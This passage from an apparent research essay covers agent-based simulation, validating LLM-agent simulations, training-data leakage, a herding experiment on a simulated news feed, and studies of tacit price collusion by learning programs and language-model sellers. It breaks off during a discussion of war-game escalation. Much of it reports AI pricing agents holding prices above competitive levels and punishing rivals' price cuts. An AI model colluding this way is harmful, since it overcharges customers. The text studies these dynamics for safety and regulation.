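The modeller Joshua Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, gave this kind of research a motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." To grow an outcome is to specify agents and local rules, run them, and see the outcome appear. Rules that pass this test have generative sufficiency. In logical notation the motto is

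∀x (¬Gx → ¬Ex),

where Gx means that someone has grown the outcome x, and Ex that someone has explained it. Growing an outcome is therefore a necessary condition for explaining it. The converse, Gx → Ex, would make it a sufficient condition, and Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, explicitly rejects that. Rules that reproduce an outcome are only a candidate explanation.

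The motto is about explaining how an outcome comes about. Epstein accepts that a proof of equilibrium can explain why an outcome lasts. The calculation for the two shops is a proof of this kind, since it shows why patient sellers would stay at the high price but not how they reached it.

Epstein gives examples of reproducing an outcome by the wrong process. A short set of mathematical instructions draws a convincing picture of a fern, but it starts with the tip, then adds a few outer branches and a piece of root, which is not how ferns grow. He also worked on a simulation of the Anasazi, who farmed a valley in Arizona until about 1300. He writes that if the simulated households reached the right places by stumbling around backwards and blindfolded, nobody would accept that as an explanation.

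The first version of the Anasazi simulation used only rules about farming and the environment. It reproduced the turning points in the population, including a crash around 1300, but some simulated households stayed in the valley, whereas the real valley emptied. Epstein infers that the valley could have supported some people and that institutions or culture probably helped to drive them out. A simulation's failure to reproduce an outcome is therefore evidence that its rules are not the whole explanation, but success would not rule out other rules that produce the same outcome.

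### Objections to the motto

Marchionni and Ylikoski consider Epstein's motto overstated, because people explained social phenomena long before anyone simulated them. A historian can trace a famine to a failed harvest and a blockaded port without simulating it. Epstein could reply that the historian has left out how thousands of households came to go hungry, and that growing an outcome doesn't strictly require a computer. But then the motto sets a standard for thorough explanations rather than a requirement that every explanation must meet.

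A more serious difficulty is equifinality, which means that different mechanisms can produce the same outcome. On Schelling's board, for example, agents that tolerate an even mix and agents that prefer an even mix both end up segregated. Epstein acknowledges the problem and says researchers then have to choose between the mechanisms using other evidence, such as laboratory experiments on how people decide. In 1999 he thought most social scientists would be lucky to have this problem, because they didn't yet have even one set of rules that reproduced the outcome they were studying.

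The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, who build such models, changed the motto to "If you don't know how you grew it, you didn't explain it." A modeller can adjust a simulation until it gives the right result without learning which of its many assumptions mattered.

### What a simulation has to vary

Marchionni and Ylikoski express this demand by distinguishing two parts of a simulation study. In the generative part, the researcher sets the rules, runs the simulation and gets the outcome, which proves that those rules can produce it. In the experimental part, the researcher changes the assumptions one after another to find out which ones the outcome depends on.

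Their example of a study with almost no experimental part is Alan Kirman and Nicolaas Vriend's model of the Marseille fish market. The same buyers and sellers meet there every day, yet prices for the same fish differ and many buyers stay loyal to one seller. In the model, sellers decide how much to stock, what to charge and whether to treat loyal customers differently. Buyers decide whom to visit and which prices to accept, and everyone repeats what has worked before. Sellers learn to treat loyal customers better because those customers bring in more money, and buyers become loyal as this happens.

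Kirman and Vriend wrote that the model explains both facts about the market. Marchionni and Ylikoski think it shows only that learning of this kind can produce them. Kirman and Vriend varied only how much the buyers differed from one another, so their results don't show whether buyers would still be loyal if, for example, they could see every price before choosing a stall.

Suppose an auditor has three candidate rules for the two shops, and all three produce an unbroken record of high prices. The auditor then runs an experiment by forcing shop B to charge the low price once, in round 10.

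| Rule that both shops follow | Rounds 1 to 9 | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge high | Both high | A high, B low | Both high | Both high |
| Copy the rival's last price | Both high | A high, B low | A low, B high | A high, B low |
| Charge low for good once either shop has done so | Both high | A high, B low | Both low | Both low |

Even nine thousand rounds of data, rather than nine, could not distinguish these rules, but a single forced price cut does. However, sellers that stopped experimenting too early would keep charging the high price after the cut, as would sellers with a fixed habit, so the auditor would need another test to separate those two.

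Researchers also vary assumptions to check that a result doesn't depend on an unrealistic simplification. For example, they might replace a flat grid with one whose edges join. If the outcome stays the same, the shape of the grid didn't matter. To explain an outcome, Marchionni and Ylikoski instead look for assumptions that have a counterpart in the real world and that change the outcome when varied within a realistic range.

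### Searching for the rules backwards

Modellers usually invent one set of rules and check whether it works. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, describes how to start from the outcome and let a computer search for rules. The researcher specifies

1. the target pattern,
2. the ingredients that rules may contain, such as "the share of neighbours like me",
3. the ways of combining them, such as addition, multiplication or "if … then",
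4. a measure of how far a simulated result is from the target,
5. a search method, and
6. a point at which to stop.

The search method imitates evolution. The program runs a simulation with each of many rules and discards the rules whose results are furthest from the target. It then makes new rules by altering the remaining ones or swapping parts between them, and repeats the process.

One search was for rules that reproduce alcohol consumption in New York State over several decades. The ingredients included the pleasure of drinking, how much others seem to drink and how strongly they seem to disapprove. Of the eight best rules Epstein lists, the closest match contains square roots nested three deep, and nobody would have proposed it as a description of how people drink. The simplest uses only the pleasure of drinking and fits worst. In another search, for rules that produce a stable mixed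 neighbourhood, the best rule combined only the share of similar neighbours and the agent's tendency to move.

The method exposes equifinality, where different rules produce the same outcome, because it finds several rules that fit. A modeller who has invented one rule that works may take its good fit as evidence that the rule is right. When a search returns eight rules that come close to reproducing the outcome, good fit can't show which of them is right. Epstein treats finding these alternatives as the purpose of the method, and says that the evidence for choosing between them has to come from the agents themselves.

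The search can only combine the factors the researcher supplies. If someone looking for the cause of a high price supplies only factors about the sellers' motives, every rule the search finds will mention a motive, even if the visibility of prices caused the high price.

### When the agents are language models

With a language model, a researcher can produce a social outcome in a simulation without writing any rules for the agents' behaviour. Epstein had already cautioned that reproducing an outcome does not by itself explain it, since a perfect recording of a soprano can sound exactly like her and still teach the listener nothing about vocal cords.

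*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed how researchers checked their simulations against reality in 35 papers that used language-model agents to simulate human social behaviour. Subjective checks, such as asking people whether a conversation seemed believable, were the main ones in 22 papers and the only ones in 15. Some researchers used another language model as the judge. About half of the papers included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider an improvement on older agent-based models. One person classified all the papers, so a second reader might have produced slightly different counts.

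Larooij and Törnberg propose three minimum requirements for checking a simulation. The check must address the mechanism or outcome the simulation is about, it must use evidence from outside the simulation, and its result must hold over several runs. The papers they reviewed often failed the first requirement. For example, if a simulation is meant to show how a ranking algorithm affects what people share, knowing that its agents write like people does little to validate it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still describes the methods for such checks as nascent.

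Cost is one reason researchers vary their simulations so little. Larooij and Törnberg consider a run with 100 agents, each interacting ten times per step for 100 steps. This takes 100,000 calls to the model, which would cost about $5 with short messages at the lowest OpenAI price in June 2025. Testing every combination of five values for each of six assumptions would take 15,625 runs and cost about $78,000, before repeating any of them.

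Pancs and Vriend could give Schelling's agents a new preference and leave everything else as it was. Nobody can do that reliably with a language model, because its rules are hidden in its weights. A researcher can change the prompt, but a sentence meant to make an agent more patient may also make it more cautious or more talkative, and the outcome may then change for a reason the researcher didn't intend. Changes to the structure, such as hiding a rival's prices, are easier to make without side effects. Studies of language-model groups may therefore find more structural causes partly because those are the ones researchers can isolate.

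### Agents that have read the research

A language model may also have read about the outcome that a simulation is meant to produce. The best-documented dispute over this possibility concerns an experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli. They repeatedly paired agents at random from a population. Both agents in a pair picked a word at the same time, gaining 100 points if the words matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents saw only their own past rounds, but the whole population eventually settled on one word.

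Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the instructions to 14 models and asked what they recognised. Most of the models identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Many also predicted that everyone would converge. The agents might therefore have been reproducing a published result, and an observer couldn't tell this from a convention that formed spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the words would help, because models could still recognise the game from its structure. They suggest inventing a game that no model can have seen.

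Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argue that the knowledge the models displayed would have prevented the population from agreeing on a word. When asked, every model they tested thought it was playing against one partner. Repeating a successful word works with one partner but can prevent agreement in a population. If two agents settle on F and two others on J, and all four stick to their word, the four will never agree. Since the populations did agree, agents must have given up words that had worked for them. In other runs, a small group that always used a different word overturned an established convention, and populations running on Llama 3.1 70B sometimes abandoned a convention without any such group.

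The reply makes it very unlikely that the agents were following a memorised script for the whole population, but their training text may still have taught them how to respond to each partner.

Agents may reproduce an outcome because they learned about it in training. How much this matters depends on what the simulation is for. If the agents stand in for people, a result copied from the literature provides no new evidence about people. But if the question is why AI agents themselves cause harm, what they learned in training is part of their disposition. For example, an AI seller that keeps prices high because it learned about cartels in training still overcharges its customers.

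In that case, agents may recognise a textbook experiment and behave differently in it than they would in a real market. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports a likely example. In an earlier test of herding, a single agent answered a question after reading how many others had chosen each answer. The test closely resembled classic conformity experiments, and advanced models recognised it at once. When agents instead had to work out one another's opinions from conversation, herding fell considerably and in some versions disappeared. The new test changed both how agents learned the others' views and how recognisable the experiment was, so recognition may explain only part of the drop.

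### Running the same agents again

Researchers can replay AI agents with a single change, which they can't do with human societies. This also makes it easier to justify the agents' rules. Epstein's simulated households were only a model of the Anasazi, so he had to argue that their rules were plausible. An auditor who reruns AI sellers with their whole deployment is using the sellers themselves, and doesn't need to check separately that they are realistic. The auditor can't copy the customers, though, so the rest of the simulation still needs that check.

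Reruns can also show how much an outcome depends on early chance events, which a single run can't show. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose and rated items from a catalogue one after another, and each recommendation added to a count that later agents could see. Following a well-known experiment on music downloads by human participants, the researchers ran several separate worlds with the same model, items and procedure. They also ran a condition in which agents saw no counts. If different items win in different worlds, the agents' tastes can't explain which one won, because the tastes were the same in each world. If the winners are no more popular than they were among agents that saw no counts, there was no herding.

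### Agentic Microphysics and its news feed

In April 2026, Pierucci and colleagues proposed applying Epstein's method to the safety of AI agents. They call their approach generative safety. Its subject is what they call agentic microphysics, the local exchanges in which one agent's output becomes another's input. The method has five stages, which they illustrate with an experiment on a simulated news feed.

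| Stage | What researchers do | In the news-feed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Choose a harmful group outcome | Herding |
| Microspecification | State local rules and conditions that might produce it | Visible likes, or position in the feed |
| Generative experimentation | Build those conditions, run them and vary them | Shuffle the items, and hide, show or plant likes |
| Intervention design | Test remedies in the same environment | No test reported |
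| Observational validation | Compare the results with deployed systems | No comparison reported |

An account of a group outcome must also meet three conditions. It must be able to generate the outcome (descriptive adequacy), as Epstein demanded. It must identify the process responsible (explanatory adequacy), as Macy and Flache required. And evidence from real systems must support that process (observational adequacy), which is close to what Larooij and Törnberg found missing.

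Pierucci and colleagues look for causes by changing one condition at a time. If the outcome changes, they count that as evidence that the condition matters, and if it stays the same, they consider the condition less likely to be part of the mechanism. The second inference is risky because two causes may each be enough to produce the outcome. Removing only one of them would then change nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would dismiss both.

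In the news-feed experiment, agents repeatedly browsed 48 items and decided which to endorse. The program shuffled the items before every visit, and agents had no memory of earlier visits. The likes were hidden, built up from the agents' own endorsements, or planted by the researchers. Agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions, however many likes the items far down the feed had. Within those first positions, agents were more likely to choose an item that had any likes, but additional likes had no systematic effect.

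Because the items were shuffled, their quality can't have determined their position, so this is good evidence that position affects what these agents choose. Pierucci and colleagues don't name the models or report the size of the effect, but *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives figures from another experiment in which posts appeared in random order. Agents responded to 85% of ordinary posts at the top of the feed and to 0.7% of those below the first ten. The top three positions received 70% of all actions.

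It is less clear that the news-feed experiment explains herding. Pierucci and colleagues define herding as agents converging on the same items because of what other agents do. An agent that always picks from the top of its feed is not responding to other agents. If every agent sees a different order, a preference for the top spreads endorsements across the catalogue. For example, if 480 agents each endorsed the top three of 48 randomly ordered items, each item would get about 30 endorsements.

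| | Every agent sees the same order | Every agent sees a new random order |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents pick the top three** | Three items get 480 endorsements each | Each item gets about 30 |
| **Agents read everything and have varied tastes** | Each item gets about 30 | Each item gets about 30 |

Agents converge only in the top left cell, where they habitually read from the top and all see the same order. The shuffled experiment belongs in the top right cell. It found a habit that could make agents converge if they were shown a different kind of feed. If the feed ranked items by likes, the habit could produce herding in the full sense, because a few early likes would move an item up to where later agents choose it. Shuffling made the effect of position clear, but it also prevented early likes from moving items up.

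The table leaves out another possible cause of convergence, which is that copies of the same model may like the same items and so agree whatever the order. The condition with hidden likes can reveal this, because any agreement there can't come from seeing others' endorsements.

Pierucci and colleagues warn that an attacker who controlled the ranking could direct the attention of many different agents at once, and they call this an architectural failure. The warning is reasonable, but the failure comes as much from the agents' reading habits as from the feed. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, similarly find that both the agents' attention and the network matter, using a mathematical model of agents that share information. When each agent's attention is narrow, the group draws on only a limited amount of independent information, however many agents join. Wide attention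 solves the problem only if influence runs both ways and every agent has the same number of connections.

In the example with 48 items, a platform could prevent convergence by shuffling the feed for each agent, or a developer could do so by having agents score every item before choosing. To find out how much the habit depends on the model, researchers would have to run other models on the same feed. To check the mechanism, a live platform would have to shuffle the feed for some of its agents and compare their choices with those of the rest. Its records alone would not be enough, because if it ranks posts by likes, the posts at the top also have the most likes.

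## What swapping agents and markets shows about price collusion

Pricing experiments test these explanations most directly, because researchers can replace one seller's model, hide a rival's prices or add a third seller while keeping the rest of the market the same. The first experiments used programs much simpler than language models.

### Learning programs and the forced price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in the detailed market described earlier, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and a single owner would charge about 1.92. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry for every price it could charge after every pair of prices in the previous round. Each entry estimates the profit from charging that price now and choosing well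 afterwards. Keppo and colleagues, who used the same kind of program, give the rule for updating an entry:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ · max Q(s′, p′)].

Here s is the previous pair of prices, p the price charged, π the profit it earned, s′ the new pair of prices, δ the discount factor and α the speed of learning. Suppose both shops in the first example have just charged the high price, and shop A's entry for charging it again is 100. A charges it, earns 6 and returns to the same situation, where its best entry is still 100. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the entry becomes 85 + 0.15 × (6 + 95), or 100.15. If both shops keep charging the high price, the entry slowly approaches 120, the discounted value of earning 6 in every round forever.

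The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues then forced one to cut its price and let both choose freely again. The other program cut its price too, and over the next several rounds both returned to the high price. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calls this pattern the signature of tacit collusion. The program retaliated without being programmed to, because a low price had a higher value in its learned table after a rival's price cut.

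This deviation test can show whether a price cut would have raised the seller's profit. In the two-shop example, a seller that cuts its price earns 8 instead of 6 in that round. If the rival responds with one round of low prices, the seller then earns 4, for a total of 12, the same as two rounds at the high price. Retaliation has to last longer than one round to deter even a very patient seller.

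The test provides less evidence about intent. Cutting a price after a rival's cut can be ordinary competition. In the detailed market, a seller that cared only about the next round's profit would charge about 1.61 against a rival at 1.80, and about 1.53 if the rival came down to 1.61. The return to the high price is stronger evidence, because two such sellers would keep cutting until they reached 1.47. But even a full cycle of punishment and forgiveness shows only a disposition, since a program with a fixed rule to punish for three rounds and then forgive would pass the test without having a goal.

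The sellers in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Lee had no known final round and no message channel like the one in Vending-Bench. Either would have revealed more about the sellers' intent.

### High prices without threats

Other researchers found high prices that didn't depend on retaliation. Abada and Lambin (2023) traced some of them to programs that had experimented too little, as in the exploration account. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) traced them to the learning rule, which can couple two programs that learn at the same time. Suppose the two shops' programs try the same price in the same rounds. Each earns 4 at the low price and 6 at the high price, but never the 8 it would earn by undercutting alone. More experimenting won't change their preference for the high price if they keep doing it in step.

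*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proves that high prices can arise when both sellers pursue their own profit and neither strategy contains a threat. One seller uses a standard learning program, and the other chooses a pricing strategy that does well against it. That strategy can be as simple as picking prices at random with fixed probabilities.

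For example, suppose one customer arrives each round, pays at most 10 and buys from the cheaper of two shops, A and B. The product costs nothing to make. Whatever A does, B randomly charges 10 in half the rounds and 5 in the other half. If A charges 4, it always makes the sale and earns 4. If it charges 9, it makes the sale half the time and earns 4.50 on average, so a program that learns well settles on 9. Customers then pay 7 on average, although competition would have brought the price down almost to zero. B earns 2.50 a round. If B had always charged 5, A would have learned to charge 4 and B would have earned nothing.

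If A were forced to cut its price, B would not respond, because it ignores A's prices. The deviation test would therefore show no retaliation, even though B's lottery keeps the price high.

### Why copies are a poor test of an agent

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven learning programs in every possible pair, including each with a copy of itself. Each pair played ten runs of ten million rounds. The two programs sold identical goods, so all the customers bought from the cheaper one. On the price index for this market, 0 is the cost of a unit, 1 is the most that customers will pay, and prices up to 0.10 are competitive.

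Most pairs ended up competitive. Two copies of a program called UCB (upper confidence bound) stayed at 0.93. In its standard form, UCB picks the price with the highest value of

m + c √(ln t / n),

where m is the average profit the price has earned so far, n is how often the program has tried it, t is the number of rounds and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected prices, so UCB never stops experimenting altogether. It also ignores the rival's prices, so it can't retaliate against a cut. Coupling is the likeliest explanation left, since two copies with the same rule and similar results will often try the same price together.

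Prices ended up competitive when UCB played five of the six other programs, and at 0.25 when it played the sixth. An auditor who tested UCB only against itself would conclude that it tends to overcharge, even though it does so with hardly any other program.

This problem affects every experiment in which all the sellers are copies of the same model. Replacing both copies of model A with copies of model B changes how each seller acts towards a given rival, and it may also change how well the sellers' habits fit together. Copies start from similar prices and make similar mistakes in the same rounds, so a high price between them could come from the model's disposition or from this similarity. Only a market that mixes A with B can begin to separate these explanations.

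PPO, the program that reached 0.25 with UCB, is a reinforcement learning method that explicitly maximises total reward over time. Its prices still ended up competitive in five of its seven pairings, so aiming for long-run profit is not enough to keep prices high.

A 2026 proof by Maiti and colleagues, which Bichler and colleagues summarise, helps explain which pricing programs compete. It concerns regret, the extra profit a seller could have made with different prices. Some programs guarantee only that no single fixed price would have done much better. Prices can stay high under that guarantee. Other programs also guarantee that the seller could not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used it. In a market for identical goods, this stronger guarantee pushes profits almost to zero. The highest price in use makes a sale only when the rival charges it too, and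 a slightly lower price would then have won all the customers instead of half. The same reasoning applies to the next highest price, and so on down. In another 2026 paper, Bichler and Hoehener checked a family of learners in markets where sellers don't know each other's costs, and found the competitive outcome stable in all 243 cases.

### Prompt wording and written plans

Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 sellers one of two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first also told them not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs of each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above what a monopoly would charge. Sellers given the first prompt also said, when asked, that a lower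 price sells more, so the second prompt didn't provide knowledge they lacked.

When one seller had the first prompt and the other had the second, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the first prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself, so self-play overestimated the price it would charge against a more aggressive rival. The rival earned the larger profit.

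The prompt's wording also affected prices with another model. When Garra repeated the comparison on DeepSeek-V3.1, prices at the market's original currency scale averaged 1.73 with the first prompt and 1.40 with the second. Because 1.40 is below the competitive price, the second prompt produced no overcharge with DeepSeek-V3.1, although it did with the first model. Fish and colleagues reran the first prompt on GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and got an average price of 1.79.

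To find out why the first prompt raised prices, Fish and colleagues examined the plans that the sellers wrote for themselves. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all as something to avoid, and about 60% of these came from sellers with the first prompt. The researchers then went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced one seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the model set that round's price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the markup that a single owner would charge. In a second set of trials, sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038.

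Both interventions also erased the seller's other notes on what it had learned. This might itself have raised or lowered prices, but it happened in both sets of trials, so it can't explain the difference of 0.077 between them. The content of the plans must have mattered. It's unclear whether the sentence about price wars raised prices by itself. If erasing the notes alone added 0.039, that sentence had no effect, and the sentences about undercutting account for the whole difference.

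These results fit the retaliation account, because fear of a price war is a belief about the rival. But the prices show little retaliation. When its rival had charged 10 cents less in one round, a seller charged about 1 cent less in the next with the first prompt, and only about 0.2 cents less with the second. A seller concerned only with the next round's profit would have cut its price by about 4 cents. These are averages, so there could still have been a few severe price wars. But Garra found a stronger response with the second prompt (1.7 cents) than with the first (0.8), even though prices were higher with the first. The sellers may have feared a punishment that their rivals rarely carried out.

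### Changing the sellers and the market

Keppo and colleagues started with two patient sellers running on the same version of DeepSeek-R1 and made one change at a time. They ran each market ten times. The percentages compare prices with the competitive price for two sellers.

| Market | Average price | Above competitive | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 22% | (starting point) |
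| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | Unclear: an instruction |
| One can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | Structure |
| One large model, one small | 1.78 | 21% | Agent |
| One language model, one Q-learner with a fixed table | 1.51 | 2% | Agent |
| One language model, one Q-learner still learning | 1.58 | 8% | Agent |
| Three patient sellers | 2.00 | 36% | Structure |
| Four patient sellers | 1.63 | 11% | Structure |
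| Five patient sellers | 1.51 | 3% | Structure |

The myopic seller's prompt told it to ignore future profit, which changes the agent only if the prompt is part of it.

The three replacements of a seller's model or program had very different effects. Using a smaller model left the price almost unchanged, though the sellers took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. Using a Q-learner brought the price close to the competitive level. This drop may be due to the Q-learner's disposition or to its mismatch with its rival, since it is a different kind of program, while the large and small language models belong to the same family. Separating these explanations would require prices for two small models and for two Q-learners, which Keppo and colleagues do not report.

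The seller that couldn't see its rival's prices had less information than before, and also less than its rival. Keppo and colleagues attribute the drop in price to this inequality. In a typical run, the seller without the data held its price at 1.60, and the other responded by settling just below, at 1.55. But they never hid the prices from both sellers, so the loss of information alone may have been enough to lower the price.

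The figures for three to five sellers need correcting because the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The next table shows the competitive price recalculated from the demand formula that Keppo and colleagues used.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Price a single owner would charge | Actual price | Above competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
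| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

Three sellers charged 2.00, exactly what a cartel would, although they might have chosen it because it is a round number. Five sellers still overcharged by 15%, based on a price of 1.51. The true figure is probably higher, because their prices never settled and 1.51 is the average of only the lowest price in each run's final round. On the market account, extra sellers should lower prices, which happened with the fourth and fifth sellers but not the third.

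### What each seller sees

Bichler and colleagues kept the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, but changed how it was deployed. In one version, the seller read a round-by-round record that included its rival's prices, and chose a price every round. In another, it read a summary of how each of its own prices had performed that left out its rival's prices. Every 50 rounds, it assigned a probability to each possible price, and a program used those probabilities to draw the actual prices.

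Both versions included Fish and colleagues' first prompt. When the sellers offered identical goods and each faced a copy of itself, customers kept 15% of the gains from trade with the first version and 95% with the second. A report that named only the model and its prompt would not have shown this difference.

The researchers then changed the parts separately in the market with slightly different goods. They ran each variation five times and scored prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a single owner would charge. The index stayed at about 1 when sellers gave probabilities instead of a price, and also when their record was shortened. Hiding each seller's prices from the other roughly halved the index, as did replacing the record with a summary. In the full second version, the index was 0.13. Results varied a lot between runs, so the exact sizes of these effects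 are uncertain, but what the sellers saw clearly mattered more than how they gave their prices.

Unlike Keppo and colleagues' experiment, these runs include a condition where the prices are hidden from both sellers. Hiding them lowered prices, so unequal information isn't necessary for the effect. Some of the overcharge remained, perhaps because a seller can still notice a rival's price cut when its own sales drop.

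Hiding rivals' prices would probably not help with simpler programs. In tests, learning programs that used the rival's price to calculate what their other possible prices would have earned were pricing competitively within 10,000 rounds of playing one another, while pairs that learned only from their own sales typically took about 600,000. Because seeing rivals' prices helped these programs compete but helped the language models keep prices high, a regulator who wants to restrict that information has to know which kind of seller is in the market.

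The high-priced version of the language model also adjusted to its rival. In one run, it faced a rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step after a round without one. The language model matched the rule's price, and because a tie counted as a sale for both, their prices climbed from near cost to the maximum in 21 rounds. In another run, it faced a fast learner that always priced one or two steps below it and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and the price index fell to about 0.35. Each is a single run, but together they are hard to reconcile with a fixed habit of charging high prices.

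### Markets that mix models

Lee tested markets of four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies. Four markets had sellers that all used the same model, six had two sellers on one model and two on another, and one had a seller on each of the four models. Each of these 11 markets ran 20 times for 200 rounds. Lee's main index measures profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a single owner of all four shops would earn.

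In the same-model markets, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's score was negative because its sellers overpriced, not because they competed. They charged 2.62 on average, well above the 2.05 that a single owner would charge, and drove customers away. Rules and prompts were the same throughout, so these differences come from the models, either from their dispositions or from how copies of each model interact.

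The mixed markets help separate these possibilities. If similarity alone kept profits high, every mixed market should have scored below the average of its models' same-model markets.

| Sellers | Profit index | Average of the same-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
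| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The three pairings with Gemini scored above that average, and the rest scored below it. Lee's explanation is that Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00, higher than the other models usually did, and that most sellers cut their prices quickly and then held them from around round 30, so the market tended to stay at the level it had reached by then. However, none of the seven differences remains significant on Lee's main test after correcting for multiple comparisons. The evidence about mixing models is therefore only suggestive, although there is strong evidence that the models differ.

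In the market that Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared, the Gemini sellers brought about the high prices, but the DeepSeek sellers profited more from them. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 and scored 0.59, while DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and scored 0.87. An investigator who looked for the seller that gained most would wrongly blame DeepSeek for the high prices.

Lee's data also show how sellers reacted to being undercut. If three sellers charge 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, so sellers had an incentive to undercut. Yet after round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18% of the time. About a third of the Gemini sellers and two fifths of the Claude sellers never changed their price after that round. This looks more like sellers that had stopped experimenting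 than sellers deterred by the threat of retaliation. But these figures include undercuts of as little as one cent, and larger ones might have provoked a stronger reaction. Forcing one seller to charge 1.50 would have tested this.

In four of the 20 Gemini markets, the price stayed at the opening 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. Sellers that wanted a high joint profit would have cut their prices to about 2.05. Sellers that cared only about their own profit would also have cut their prices, since a price war would normally, at worst, have returned them to the competitive price, where they would have earned more. In their notes, the sellers described staying at 3.00 as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Habit explains these runs better than a cartel or a threat does, at least for a small model with its reasoning set to the minimum.

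### Two models under the same changes

None of these studies tests every type of agent in every structure. Keppo and colleagues come closest, because they repeated some of their markets with GPT-5-mini, five times each.

| Market | DeepSeek-R1 version | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| The same, but one can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Two myopic sellers | 1.47 | 1.05 |

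Hiding the prices from one seller lowered the average price by 22.5 cents with each model. Measured in cents, the effect did not depend on the model, which is evidence that the model and the visibility of prices can have separate effects. As a share of the overcharge, the effect differed a lot, at about 69% with the first model and 27% with the second. With so few runs, the exact match in cents is partly luck.

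Telling both sellers to be myopic instead of patient lowered the price by 33 cents with the first model and by $1.27 with GPT-5-mini. The myopic GPT-5-mini sellers were told to maximise the current round's profit, but they did not. With its rival charging $1.05, either seller could have more than tripled its profit for the round by charging about $1.33.

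## Whether escalation comes from hostile goals or mutual fear

Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether wars start because some states want conquest, or because states that only want safety frighten one another. The same question arises when AI agents playing the leaders of rival countries escalate, meaning they move to more severe actions, such as from protests to air strikes.

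In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war into three levels, depending on whether they locate the cause in leaders and human nature, in the internal make-up of states, or in the system of states, which has no authority above the states to keep the peace. Waltz thought that the system makes war possible, and that leaders and states explain why a particular war happens. Roughly, in a war game between AI agents, the model is like the leader, its instructions and the rest of its deployment are like the state, and the interaction structure is like the system.

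Robert Jervis contrasted two models of escalation in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive and treats concessions as weakness, so firmness keeps the peace. In the spiral model, both sides want security, but when one arms to protect itself, the other feels threatened and arms too, which seems to confirm the first side's fear. Firmness then makes things worse, and reassurance helps. The spiral model rests on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe.

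### A security dilemma in numbers

Suppose two countries each choose whether to attack or hold back. Each gets 6 if both hold back and 2 if both attack. A country that holds back while the other attacks gets 0. A country that wants only security gets 4 for attacking a rival that holds back, which is less than the 6 it gets from peace. A hostile country gets 8 for the same attack.

Let q be the probability that the rival will attack, and T the payoff from attacking a peaceful rival. Attacking instead of holding back then changes a country's expected payoff by

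(1 − q)(T − 6) + q(2 − 0).

For the hostile country this is always 2, so it attacks regardless of what it expects the other country to do. For the security-seeking country it is 4q − 2, so it attacks only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to be attacked. "Fear" here means only this expectation of being attacked, whether or not an AI agent feels anything.

Jervis's spiral can push a peaceful country over that threshold. Suppose the country thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is hostile and will attack, and then sees the rival buy weapons, as a hostile rival always would. If it believes that half of all peaceful countries would also buy them, its estimate rises to 46%, and it still holds back. If it doesn't realise how threatening it looks, and so believes that only a tenth would, its estimate rises to 81%, and it attacks.

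| Situation | Security-seeking country | Hostile country |
|---|---|---|
| An attack by the rival seems 81% likely | Attacks | Attacks |
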